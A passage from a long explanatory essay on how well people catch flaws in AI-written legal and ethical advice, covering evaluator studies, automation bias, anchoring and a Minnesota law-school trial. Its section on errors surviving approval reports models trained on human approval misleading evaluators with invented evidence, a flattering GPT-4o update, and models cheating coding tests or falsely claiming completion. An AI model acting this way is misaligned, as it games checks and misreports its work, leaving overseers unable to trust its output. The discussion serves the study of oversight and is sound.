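|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted a paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Contradicted itself | 5 | 0 |
| Ignored a whole paper when asked about several | 1 | 2 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented details of a citation, such as its authors | 1 | 8 |

The last row is striking because these people had written the papers. The single unprompted report came from a scientist who happened to see an error in their own name. (The paper's table gives eight for the checklist stage, though its text names only five of them.)

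The scientists probably overlooked these errors because they didn't expect them. A colleague who understood a paper well enough to discuss it would be unlikely to cite page 13 of a ten-page article, as the AI did earlier in the study. Evaluators therefore seem to need some knowledge of how AI fails, as well as of the subject.

The study doesn't show how large this effect is. Some scientists may have received no answers with a given error, so the counts are not catch rates. Nobody reread the answers without the checklist, so rereading alone might have helped. Current models may invent fewer citation details than the small model did.

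One of the scientists worried more about omissions. Eight of the ten scientists noticed without prompting when an answer missed the main point, which is unsurprising because they had made that point themselves. Other readers would not know that the AI had ignored an important section unless they had read the paper closely.

In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect support for the idea that knowing about AI helps people check its output. Over six studies with 1,341 people, they developed a questionnaire about whether people verify AI output, want to learn how models work and fail, and reflect on the consequences of relying on them. People with higher scores used more varied checks and judged a chatbot's claims more accurately in a fact-checking task. This is only a correlation, and careful people may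 be both more likely to learn about AI and better at checking facts.

### Novices and experts on the same AI work

The most direct way to compare the two views would be to give novices and experts the same AI work and see which flaws each group finds, but few studies have done this. The scientists were not compared with lay readers, and the raters of the teaching videos were not compared with biologists.

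Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with graduate training and lay readers to compare pairs of passages that imitated award-winning authors. In each pair, a trained writer had written one passage and an AI the other, and the readers didn't know which was which. When the AI worked only from prompts, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, while the lay readers' preferences were mixed. After the researchers trained a model further on individual authors' complete works, both groups favoured the AI's passages. The trained writers apparently saw weaknesses in the prompted AI's passages that lay readers did not, though the study measured only preferences, and trained writers may simply share a taste.

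*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025) comes closer to measuring missed errors. Shekar and colleagues had doctors sort AI answers to patients' questions by accuracy. Lay participants then rated the inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as answers doctors had written. However, the lay participants did a different task from the doctors, and medical answers are easier to check against a known truth than advice on whether to settle a lawsuit.

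Neither study covers legal memos or moral advice. A lawyer would very plausibly find more flaws in Tom's memo than Tom would, but the support for this is mainly examples like the missing ruling, and nobody seems to know how many more she would find.

### Do people know when they can't judge?

A client who can't judge a memo may not realise this, and so may not ask for help. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in "Unskilled and Unaware of It" (1999) that people who lack a skill often don't notice that they lack it. They tested students on humour, grammar and logic, then asked them how they compared with others. Students in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average, but placed themselves at about the 62nd.

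Kruger and Dunning argue that recognising a correct sentence takes much the same knowledge of grammar as writing one. If so, unskilled people should also be bad at judging other people's work. In one of their studies, students graded five classmates' grammar tests. The weakest students' grades matched the real scores less closely than the strongest students' did, and seeing better work didn't lead the weakest students to lower their opinion of their own.

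Critics have argued that the pattern in the self-estimates could be a statistical artefact. If nobody had any idea how well they did and everyone guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is the 12.5th percentile, would overestimate themselves by 52.5 points. The top quarter, whose true average is the 87.5th, would underestimate themselves by 22.5 points. The result would resemble Kruger and Dunning's graph, even though the unskilled were no worse than anyone else at assessing themselves.

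Later studies used methods designed to avoid this problem. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) found no clear sign of the effect when they compared people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test scores. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), with much larger samples, found that poor performers were somewhat worse at telling which of their answers were right. The effect is probably real but smaller than the original graph suggests.

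Even if the objection is right and everyone is bad at judging their own competence, a client's feeling that she has understood the memo is still poor evidence that she has. The objection also does little to weaken the evidence from grading other people's tests, because that evidence doesn't depend on self-estimates.

Experts' feelings can be unreliable too. Daniel Kahneman spent decades documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others who make good decisions quickly. In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009), they agreed that expert intuition deserves trust only when the environment contains reliable cues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Long-range political forecasters meet neither condition, but experienced nurses on wards for premature babies meet both and can sometimes recognise an infection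 before a blood test confirms it.

Hogarth and colleagues' work on wicked environments concerns mostly the second condition. The first matters because some fields may not contain cues worth learning, and in those fields even perfect feedback would not produce good intuition. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that a professional can have sound intuitions about one task and not another. A lawyer who appears before the same judge every month may know well how the judge treats late filings but have no reliable instinct about which clients should settle.

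AI can also make reliable intuitions misleading. A law partner who has learned that clumsy prose usually goes with careless research may wrongly trust an AI's research because it is smoothly written.

### Choosing whom to believe

A person who can't judge the work directly can still look for evidence about its source. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the American philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Tom would face the same problem if his lawyer disagreed with the AI's memo.

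Goldman accepted that novices often can't assess an expert's premises, but he thought they could notice how two experts argue, for instance whether one has good answers to the other's objections. This evidence is much weaker with AI, because a language model can respond to almost any objection within seconds, for either side. Tom could ask it to argue that the clause is enforceable. If he finds that argument as convincing as the original memo, he will know that he can't settle the question by how convincing an argument sounds.

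Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they merely follow one another. Goldman imagined a guru whose disciples believe whatever he says, so even a thousand of them agreeing with him adds no evidence. AI models don't follow one another in this way, but they share much of their training data, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent lawyers. *Credible, Not Always Correct* examined 153 Reddit accounts of using AI for legal problems, 15 of which described comparing several models.

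Users who ask other people about the advice get different responses in AI technology forums and legal forums. Posts in the technology forums drew an average of 38.4 reactions, compared with 2.5 in the legal forums. But only 11.3% of reactions in the technology forums discussed the substance of the legal problem, compared with 65.9% in the legal forums. Supportive reactions outnumbered sceptical ones by 1.4 to 1 in the technology forums, while sceptical reactions outnumbered supportive ones by more than six to one in the legal forums. An AI model sorted these reactions, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, a user who takes the number of approving replies as a sign of expert agreement will probably trust the wrong forum.

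Credentials are also less useful for judging AI systems than for judging lawyers. A lawyer's licence shows that she passed an examination and that a regulator can discipline her for bad work. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a score on a legal benchmark or bar exam. That score measures average performance on the test, often by an earlier version of the system, and is weak evidence of how well the system handles non-compete clauses in Tom's state. It also doesn't make anyone answerable for the advice.

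A lawyer who bills by the hour may gain from a long dispute, whereas the AI has no stake in what happens to Tom. But its developer wants him to keep using it, and a system that agrees with its users may please them more. In the experiment on charitable giving, ChatGPT affirmed people's plans far more often than human advisers did. Tom therefore has more reason to worry that the AI's advice will match what he hopes to hear than that it will favour his employer.

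Goldman thought track records could help most. A novice can't calculate when the next eclipse will occur, but she can look at the sky on the predicted day. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, the novice has a reason to trust the astronomer on matters that nobody can check by simple observation.

Among the Reddit accounts that described a clear result from using AI, favourable outcomes outnumbered adverse ones by about 20 to 1. But people may be more inclined to write about their successes, and a success may not show that the advice was right. One user reported that a landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving an AI-drafted letter that cited the law. The landlord may have given in because the letter looked like a lawyer's, in which case it might have worked just as well if its legal claims had been false.

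About 17% of the accounts described checking the advice against other models, legal sources or professionals. The true share may be higher, because people don't always mention what they checked. The paper explains the rest by suggesting that users acted on advice that sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. That is plausible, but a post that doesn't mention checking can't show why its writer was satisfied with the advice.

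### Surface cues and automation bias

Even people who have agreed to evaluate an answer carefully can end up judging it by how it looks. In a study by Oliveira and colleagues, three evaluators rated answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They tended to give higher ratings to long answers with many references, whether or not the references were relevant. In response to a question about what bus passengers are owed after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat wrote 386, but the extra length did not reflect better information.

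References made an invented event look real. Gemini described a Brussels summit on AI and democracy that never took place, and cited credible sources that discussed related topics but not the summit. In another answer, it correctly said that a supposed UNESCO charter did not exist, then speculated about the changes the charter might have made. None of the evaluators reported the speculation.

The evaluators also mixed up correctness with depth, and relevance with consistency. Some gave high scores alongside critical comments. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the evaluators had reduced a detailed scoring form to a few general impressions. Listing many criteria therefore doesn't guarantee that people judge each one separately.

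This is a very small study. The evaluators and the two analysts who interpreted their ratings all belonged to the same research team, and the study did not test whether length or references caused the higher ratings. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence about length. In their experiments, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers even though the extra text did not make the answers more accurate.

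Surface cues can mislead readers who don't know that a machine wrote the text. When people know they are using a machine, they can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept its output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. This bias predates language models. In experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), people monitored simulated flight instruments, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed more of the events it failed to report than people who had no aid. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies of software that advises doctors and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

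Automation bias is still a concern even though people chose ethical advice less often once they knew that an AI had written it. Those readers were choosing between two advisers, whereas a lawyer with an AI-written memo to review and six more waiting has to decide whether to spend another two hours reading cases. She may distrust AI in general and still skip the check. Bowkis and colleagues expect the volume of AI-written research to put reviewers under similar pressure.

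### How many flaws would an evaluator catch?

Dong and colleagues measured how often 12 raters noticed errors in an AI judge's scores. The raters first scored each of 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, without help. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

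The researchers counted an error as caught if a rater's agreement with the AI's score was 1 or 2 out of 5. The raters caught 44% of the 26 usable planted errors. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. They also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores.

A catch rate alone is a poor measure of skill, because someone who objects to half of all scores at random will catch about half of the errors. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well people can tell errors from correct work and how readily they object.

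Suppose that each AI score gives a rater some degree of suspicion. Errors arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct scores look suspicious and some errors look fine. The rater objects whenever her suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for errors and for correct scores, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

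The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(.50) is 0 and smaller proportions give negative values. For these raters, z(.44) is −0.15 and z(.10) is −1.28, so d′ is −0.15 + 1.28, or about 1.13. Random guessing gives a d′ of 0. With a d′ of 1.13, a rater who saw one planted error and one correct score should find the error more suspicious about 79% of the time. Dong and colleagues estimate 77%, using the full range of agreement ratings.

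Suppose an evaluator with the same ability reads 100 passages of an AI-written report, 20 of them flawed. At these rates she catches about 9 flaws, misses 11 and flags 8 sound passages. The other rows of this table keep d′ at 1.13 but change how readily she flags a passage.

| False-alarm rate | Flaws caught | Flaws missed | Sound passages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
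| 2% | 4 | 16 | 2 | 69% |
| 10% | 9 | 11 | 8 | 52% |
| 30% | 15 | 5 | 24 | 38% |

An evaluator can thus catch more flaws just by becoming more suspicious, but then she has to investigate many more sound passages. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If Tom could lose his livelihood because of a memo, it may be reasonable to accept a false-alarm rate of 30% instead of 10%, which adds 16 unnecessary checks but finds six more flaws. In the middle row, she raises no objection to 83 passages, and about 13% of those are flawed, compared with 20% of all the passages before she started.

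Her flags become less useful as flaws become rarer. If only 5 of the 100 passages were flawed, she would catch 2 and flag about 10 sound ones, so roughly four in five of her objections would be mistaken. She might then object less. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Better AI could therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch, even if they are no subtler.

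The table is only an illustration, because the raters were checking scores rather than passages, and their task was easier in some ways. They had already scored each video themselves, so a planted error often contradicted a judgement they had just made. The researchers also dropped planted errors that required outside knowledge to detect, which would have excluded an error like an omitted ruling. The raters caught larger errors more often, with the rate rising from 29% for errors of two points to 55% for errors of four.

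Catching an error matters only if the evaluator acts on it. The raters changed their own scores in 21% of the cases where they saw a planted error and in 17% of the cases where the AI was right. This small difference is not necessarily a failure, because a rater who spots a wrong AI score can sensibly keep her own. A lawyer checking a memo, however, has to change any wrong sentence she finds.

### Errors that survive approval

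These calculations treat an AI's errors as unrelated to the evaluator's weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training connects the two. Developers often train language models partly on human approval, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that people rated highly. People mark an answer down only for errors they notice, so training tends to remove those errors and leave the ones evaluators are least likely to catch.

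In an invented example, a model makes 60 obvious errors, of which evaluators catch 90%, and 40 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They catch 58 of the 100. If training removes exactly those 58, 6 obvious errors and 36 subtle ones remain. With the same skill, the evaluators would catch about 9 of these 42, so their catch rate would fall from 58% to 21%.

The model also makes fewer errors than before, and even the number that slip past the evaluators falls, from 42 to 33. If training did nothing else, it would make an evaluator's catch rate look worse without making the work more dangerous. The danger grows if people still rely on the evaluator's approval as much as they did when she caught most errors.

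A more serious problem arises if training also creates errors. If evaluators prefer a confident memo to one that admits doubt, training can teach the model to sound confident when the law is unsettled. The model then makes mistakes it would not otherwise have made, because evaluators approve of them. Bowkis and colleagues expect that this pressure could make errors steadily harder to spot. Human professionals also write to please their reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues think that training optimises AI for approval more strongly.

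AI errors may also be harder to catch because they need not resemble human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that writes a test of whether a model behaves deceptively and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. The scientists who missed invented citation details in their own papers may have had the same difficulty.

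Wen and colleagues tested the effect of training models on human approval in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for such training, on small models that answered questions about long texts and wrote programs. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. After the training, evaluators approved of the models' work more often, but the models were no better at the tasks. Evaluators also became more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

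The trained models also made errors that the evaluators' usual checks were likely to miss. When answering questions, the models backed up wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. Their faulty programs more often passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to run. The researchers could measure this only because both tasks had answer keys. The effect might have been smaller with more time or stronger evaluators.

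Those models are now far out of date, but developers have since run into similar problems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people, and later said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests from 2026 that gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%.

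The later evidence supports the general worry more than the specific mechanism, in which training on human approval teaches models to mislead people. The GPT-4o case fits that mechanism well, because OpenAI traced the flattery partly to users' approval. The coding results are harder to interpret. Developers also reward models for passing automated tests, and a model could learn to cheat on those tests without misleading a person. None of these results repeats Wen and colleagues' comparison of evaluators' mistakes before and after training, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

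Flaws that evaluators miss could affect AI training more in law and ethics than in mathematics. A developer can use software to check some proofs and reward only the valid ones. No such check exists for advice on whether to settle a lawsuit, so developers have to rely more on the preferences of evaluators or of AI models that imitate them. If those evaluators seldom notice when advice omits a relevant ruling, training does little to discourage the omission.

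## What happens when people revise with AI?

An evaluator who finds a flaw in an AI-written memo usually has to fix it, and she may well use AI again to do so. How she combines her own work with the AI's affects which flaws she is likely to notice, and may also affect how well she will notice them in a few years.

Tom's lawyer could ask AI to draft a memo about his non-compete clause and then correct the draft. She could write the memo herself and have AI revise it. Or she could write her own memo, get another from an AI system that has not seen hers, and compare the two.

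If she corrects an AI draft, the AI has already selected the questions the memo covers. She may restore the missing half of the quotation but never ask whether a court can shorten the restriction, because the draft doesn't mention it.

If AI revises a draft she wrote, she has already chosen which questions it addresses, but the AI can change her answers. Suppose she writes that a judge "may shorten the restriction if the employer drafted it in good faith", and the AI trims this to "may shorten the restriction". The new sentence reads better but drops a condition that could decide Tom's case. Software that highlights changes will show her the missing words, but she still has to see why they matter.

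Comparing two separate memos gives her specific things to look into. If only one of them discusses shortened restrictions, she knows to research that point. This method takes the longest because she has to write a full memo, and it can't reveal an omission that both memos share. For a quicker version, she can take 15 minutes before reading the AI's draft to list the questions the memo should answer.

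### Anchoring on a first draft

Anchoring is the tendency of a first value or idea to pull later judgements towards it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, then asked them to estimate the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

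A draft is more informative than a spin of a wheel, so it is often sensible to let it influence you, but its flaws influence you too. In "Design Fixation" (1991), Jansson and Smith asked engineering students to design a spill-proof coffee cup without a straw or mouthpiece. Students who first saw an example with both were more likely to include these features in their own designs, despite the instructions.

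AI can strengthen this effect. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) showed 60 people an example of a design and asked them to sketch ideas of their own. Those who used an AI image generator stuck more closely to the example than those who worked unaided, and produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas.

A draft can also shift what a writer believes. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and their posts and later survey answers leaned towards that side.

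The order of work seems to matter. In *Timing Matters* (2025), Qin and colleagues had 60 people use a language model for a writing task, either from the start or after thinking of ideas alone. Those who used it from the start had fewer original ideas. This finding gives some support for listing the questions before reading the AI's draft.

An opinion piece from Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, warns of a similar problem in legal work. In what it calls the "First Draft Trap", a lawyer who gets a confident answer too early will polish it instead of questioning it. That is plausible, but the experiments above mostly rewarded variety and originality, and a lawyer often needs the standard answer. A good AI draft could anchor her on the right framework.

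### The Minnesota trial

Early trials of AI in legal work measured what people produced while they had access to it. Choi and colleagues found in 2024 that where GPT-4 improved students' work at all, the least skilled students gained the most. Schwarcz and colleagues later tested o1-preview and Vincent AI. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that students' work contained 11 invented facts with o1-preview, three with Vincent AI and four without AI. Neither result shows what students would understand after they stopped using AI.

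Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (April 2026). They recruited about 100 second- and third-year law students at the University of Minnesota and paid them partly based on how well they did. They expected that students who used AI to understand some legal materials would struggle to apply them without it.

The problem concerned restrictions on personal property that bind later owners, such as a condition on what a buyer may do with a machine. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's review that quotes the paper at length, describes four tasks:

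| Task | Time limit | AI-exposed group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the rule and its exceptions from five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions, closed book | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Apply the rule to a client's problem, with the summary to hand | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the memo about the client | 20 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

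The first task resembles correcting an AI draft, and in the last, AI revises a person's own work. No group wrote a draft alone and then compared it with an AI draft.

The researchers told the AI-exposed group how to use Gemini. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says that students had to upload the sources, ask for the rule, then read the sources and check the AI's version against them. They could ask follow-up questions about anything unclear. These were favourable conditions for correcting a draft, because the whole answer lay within five sources. The problem in Tom's case, a missing appeal ruling, could have arisen only if the ruling was among those five.

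Students with AI wrote much better summaries and finished sooner. *Research Insights*, Minnesota Law's own account, puts the improvement at 50% to 70%. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the students who had used AI did no worse on the multiple-choice questions and wrote better memos about the client, although nobody had AI for the memos.

When the researchers controlled for the quality of each student's summary, the AI group's later advantage disappeared. Schwarcz considers it clear that AI helped students understand the rule better, and that this understanding carried over to their later work.

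Another explanation is that the AI group worked from better notes, since students could consult their own summaries while writing about the client. A student who had learned nothing extra could still have written a better memo by following a clearer summary. Controlling for the summary's quality would make the advantage disappear under either explanation.

The multiple-choice questions distinguish the two explanations better because students answered them from memory. According to the abstract reprinted in *To AI or not to AI…* (2026), AI did not reduce comprehension on these questions. The abstract doesn't report a gain either, though six questions could easily miss a small one. Whether a lawyer remembers the rule or has it in her notes may not matter to a client, but it matters a good deal when judging whether she is learning.

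In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), one reader doubted that the control group could absorb the sources and write a memo in 75 minutes. Schwarcz replied that the packet had fewer than 5,000 words, that the researchers had tested the limit beforehand, and that the control group took 69.46 minutes on average. He sees this as a sign that the students had enough time, but an average so close to the limit could also mean that many of them ran out. The researchers don't know how long anyone spent reading. If the control group skimmed, part of AI's benefit came from relieving time pressure, and a lawyer with more time might gain less.

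### Did AI make the stronger memos worse?

In the last task, everyone used AI to revise the memo about the client. Weaker memos tended to improve and stronger ones to get worse, in many cases by a modest amount. The researchers had expected all of them to improve. (TaxProf Blog attributes this result to bringing AI in early, but the revision came at the end, after students had drafted the memo without AI.)

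Regression to the mean could produce this pattern even if the AI did nothing. A memo with a very high grade is probably good, but its graders were probably also a little generous. If graders mark it again and make fresh errors, its grade will on average fall towards the mean. Memos with very low grades will rise for the same reason. With equally spread grades both times, the expected second grade is

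mean + *r* × (first grade − mean)

where *r* is the reliability of the grading. Normally a student's luck on the day would fade too, but here the revised memo starts from the same text, so only the graders' errors count.

Suppose the mean grade is 60 out of 100. This table shows what to expect for a strong draft that got 75 and a weak one that got 45. A single professor's grades had a reliability of .58 in Klein and Hart's study, and .90 would be excellent for essays.

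| Reliability of grading | True effect of AI revision | Strong draft (75) becomes | Weak draft (45) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| .58 | None | 68.7 | 51.3 |
| .58 | Every memo gains 3 points | 71.7 | 54.3 |
| .90 | None | 73.5 | 46.5 |
| .90 | Every memo gains 3 points | 76.5 | 49.5 |

In the second row, strong memos seem to get worse even though the AI improved every one of them. In the last row, the grading is reliable enough for the improvement to show. The extent to which the Minnesota result is real therefore depends heavily on how consistently the graders marked.

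Neither the abstract nor Schwarcz's interview mentions regression to the mean. Random assignment doesn't rule it out, because both groups revised with AI. A researcher can rule it out by having two sets of graders mark every draft, using one set of grades to pick out the strong drafts and the other to measure how they changed.

The spread of the grades can also help distinguish a real effect from regression to the mean. Regression to the mean leaves the spread unchanged, because other memos receive lucky grades the second time and take the top places. If AI made the memos more alike, the spread should shrink. Midwest Frontier AI, whose author commented on a draft of the paper, describes a "leveling effect" that preserved the overall ranking but made people more average. This is evidence of a real effect if it means that the spread of all the grades shrank. If it means only that the averages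 for the initially strong and weak memos moved closer together, regression to the mean explains it just as well.

Schwarcz offers an explanation, which he calls speculation. The students were near the end of a tiring three-hour experiment, with 20 minutes left. He thinks the AI made careful wording vaguer and more repetitive, and that students missed this because they already knew what they had meant. His explanation fits the invented sentence about good faith. A commenter on Leiter Reports adds that AI may make work competent while removing the odd features that make some of it excellent.

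This effect may also depend on the model. Schwarcz recalls that GPT-4 helped weaker students and hurt some stronger ones in his earlier research, whereas o1-preview and Vincent AI helped both. These results count against any general rule that AI makes good lawyers perform worse. Schwarcz suspects that having AI revise finished work under time pressure carries its own risk. The advice to avoid such revision when tired seems sensible even if the grades exaggerate the harm.

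### How do people learn to check?

In *Hill v. Foundation Media* (2026), Arun Subramanian, a federal judge in New York, worried about what years of working with AI do to a lawyer. A three-hour laboratory study can't show that.

On 22 September 2026, a judge dismissed a copyright infringement suit that a man without a lawyer had brought against a company. Two days later, the judge ordered the company's lead counsel to say whether AI had helped to write a brief, and whether certain quotations and a citation came from AI output that nobody had checked. On 29 September, he declined to punish anyone but called the episode a "wakeup call". According to the law firm Duane Morris, the judge warned clients against insisting on AI-assisted briefs just to save money, and said that overreliance on AI may stunt young lawyers' development. He suggested that firms consider having people write the first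 draft. His remarks about training were advisory.

Duane Morris describes the risk as circular, because firms rely on lawyers to catch the AI's errors, but those lawyers learned to recognise errors by doing the research and drafting that AI now does. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) that good legal instincts come from "getting the reps in". In Law360's *ABA Flags AI Fears*, Claudia Ray, a member of the American Bar Association's task force on AI, asks whether a generation of new lawyers will be worse at their jobs.

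In *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, Cline (2026) argues that AI disrupts three ways lawyers gain expertise: drafting, following associations from one source to another, and learning how sure to be when the law is unclear. Following associations may matter most for noticing omissions. A lawyer who once came across rulings on shortened restrictions while looking for something else may remember them when she reads Tom's memo. The paper reports no experiment, however, and because lawyers get poor feedback, the old apprenticeship may have taught them less than they believe.

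If young lawyers do learn less, checking could eventually stop being worthwhile. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, models when it pays to inspect a piece of work:

*g* × Δ*q* ≥ *c*

Here *g* is how reliably an inspection tells better work from worse, from 0 to 1, Δ*q* is the difference in value between the two, and *c* is the cost of inspecting. Cao applies this to telling work that reflects long human learning from work that doesn't, but the same arithmetic works for telling sound memos from unsound ones. If a sound memo is worth $5,000 more than an unsound one and a lawyer's *g* is .4, her check is worth $2,000, so a client should pay $1,500 for it. If the next generation of lawyers has a *g* of .2, the check is worth only $1,000 and the client should skip it. Scarcity could also lead the client to skip the $2,000 check, by raising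 its price to $2,500.

Much of the evidence on AI measures performance rather than learning, so it leaves open whether people learn less. In "Learning Versus Performance" (2015), the psychologists Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork distinguish performance, how well people do during practice, from learning, the lasting change that practice produces. Conditions that improve one can harm the other. For example, a student who copies a solution performs perfectly but may learn nothing.

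Three randomised studies from 2025 and 2026 tested people again after taking the AI away. Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students a plain chatbot, a tutoring version that offered hints instead of answers, or no AI while they practised mathematics. Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Lira and colleagues (*Learning Not Cheating*, 2025) had people practise writing cover letters with or without AI.

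| Trial | Result while using AI | Result later without AI | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, legal tasks | Much faster, slightly better work | Not tested | – |
| Bednar and colleagues, legal memos | Summaries 50% to 70% better | Better memo, no loss on the quiz | Same session |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Practice scores 48% higher | Exam scores 17% lower | Same session |
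| Bastani and colleagues, tutoring version | Practice scores 127% higher | No significant difference | Same session |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | Not significantly faster | Quiz score of 50%, against 67% without AI | Same session |
| Lira and colleagues, cover letters | Less effort | Better letters | One day |

Only the cover-letter study tested people after a delay of at least a day, so the others measured early learning at most. None of the studies followed people for the years it takes to train a lawyer.

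How people used AI probably explains some of the differences. The Turkish students could ask the plain chatbot for answers, and many did. Among the engineers, those who had AI write the code tended to score badly on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain concepts did much better. The Minnesota students had instructions to read the sources and question the AI, which is closer to asking for explanations. However, the engineers chose how to use AI, so the more able ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

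The programming study also comes closest to testing the skill of checking. The gap between engineers with and without AI was largest on questions about finding and explaining bugs. Those without AI had run into more errors during the task and had to fix them, which may be how they learned. This fits the judge's worry well, though programmers get much clearer feedback from a crash than lawyers get from a client who settles.

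The cover letters resemble legal and ethical advice more closely because there is no single right letter. People who practised with AI wrote better letters the next day, and in a second experiment, so did people who only saw an AI-written example that they couldn't edit. Apparently, a novice can learn something from a good example without much effort. But cover letters are short and fairly conventional, so it is easier to learn what a good one looks like than to learn to notice which ruling is missing from a memo.

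The Minnesota result and the judge's warning can therefore both be right. The students had already spent at least a year in law school, and the trial tested whether they understood one set of materials. Schwarcz himself says there are no data on long-term skills, which he regards as the biggest risk. He teaches upper-level students to use AI but bans it for his first-year students, because he thinks they need to learn to question an argument before they can question an AI's.

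He also expects experienced lawyers to lose less, since their skills are already established. But the nearest evidence from another profession suggests that experienced people can lose skill too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may have changed, but it is still a reason not to assume that a skill will last without practice.

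Duane Morris suggests that firms divide work by its purpose. In work meant to teach juniors to frame problems and choose authorities, they would do both themselves, though they could still use AI to write up their analysis. They would use AI more freely where someone can check the result mechanically. If a junior listed her own issues and authorities for Tom's memo before opening the AI's draft, she would get some practice at the part of checking that is hardest to teach, and a supervisor could see from her list whether she had thought of the missing ruling.

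## Do rubrics, AI critics and debate help people judge?

A rubric is a list of criteria, written in advance, for scoring a piece of work. A junior lawyer's list of the questions that Tom's memo should answer is a simple one. Her supervisor could also ask a second AI system to criticise the memo, or have two systems argue about its conclusion. Each aid replaces the question of whether the advice is sound with questions that are meant to be easier, and how much it helps depends on whether the evaluator can answer them.

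### A rubric that credits opposite answers

A rubric based on a single model answer penalises anyone who defensibly disagrees with it. Nagl recommends awarding points for arguments, whatever conclusion they support, and writing separate paths where different conclusions raise different questions. The short rubric below applies this approach to Tom's case, assuming the rival's office is 30 miles from his present one.

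| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that the clause must protect a legitimate interest and restrict Tom no more than that interest requires | 2 |
| Uses the facts to argue both sides of whether two years and 50 miles go too far, then takes a position | 3 |
| If it finds the clause unreasonable: asks whether a court would shorten the restriction, and whether what remains would cover the new job | 3 |
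| If it finds the clause reasonable: asks what Tom can still do, such as negotiating a release or working farther away | 3 |
| Gives advice about Monday that follows from its own conclusions | 2 |

A memo can earn points on only one of the two conditional rows, so the maximum is ten. Two memos that give Tom opposite advice could both score ten. One might argue that 50 miles is excessive, that a court would probably cut it to 20, and that Tom can therefore start on Monday. The other might argue that his employer has customers across the whole area, that the clause is reasonable, and that Tom should stay away until his employer releases him.

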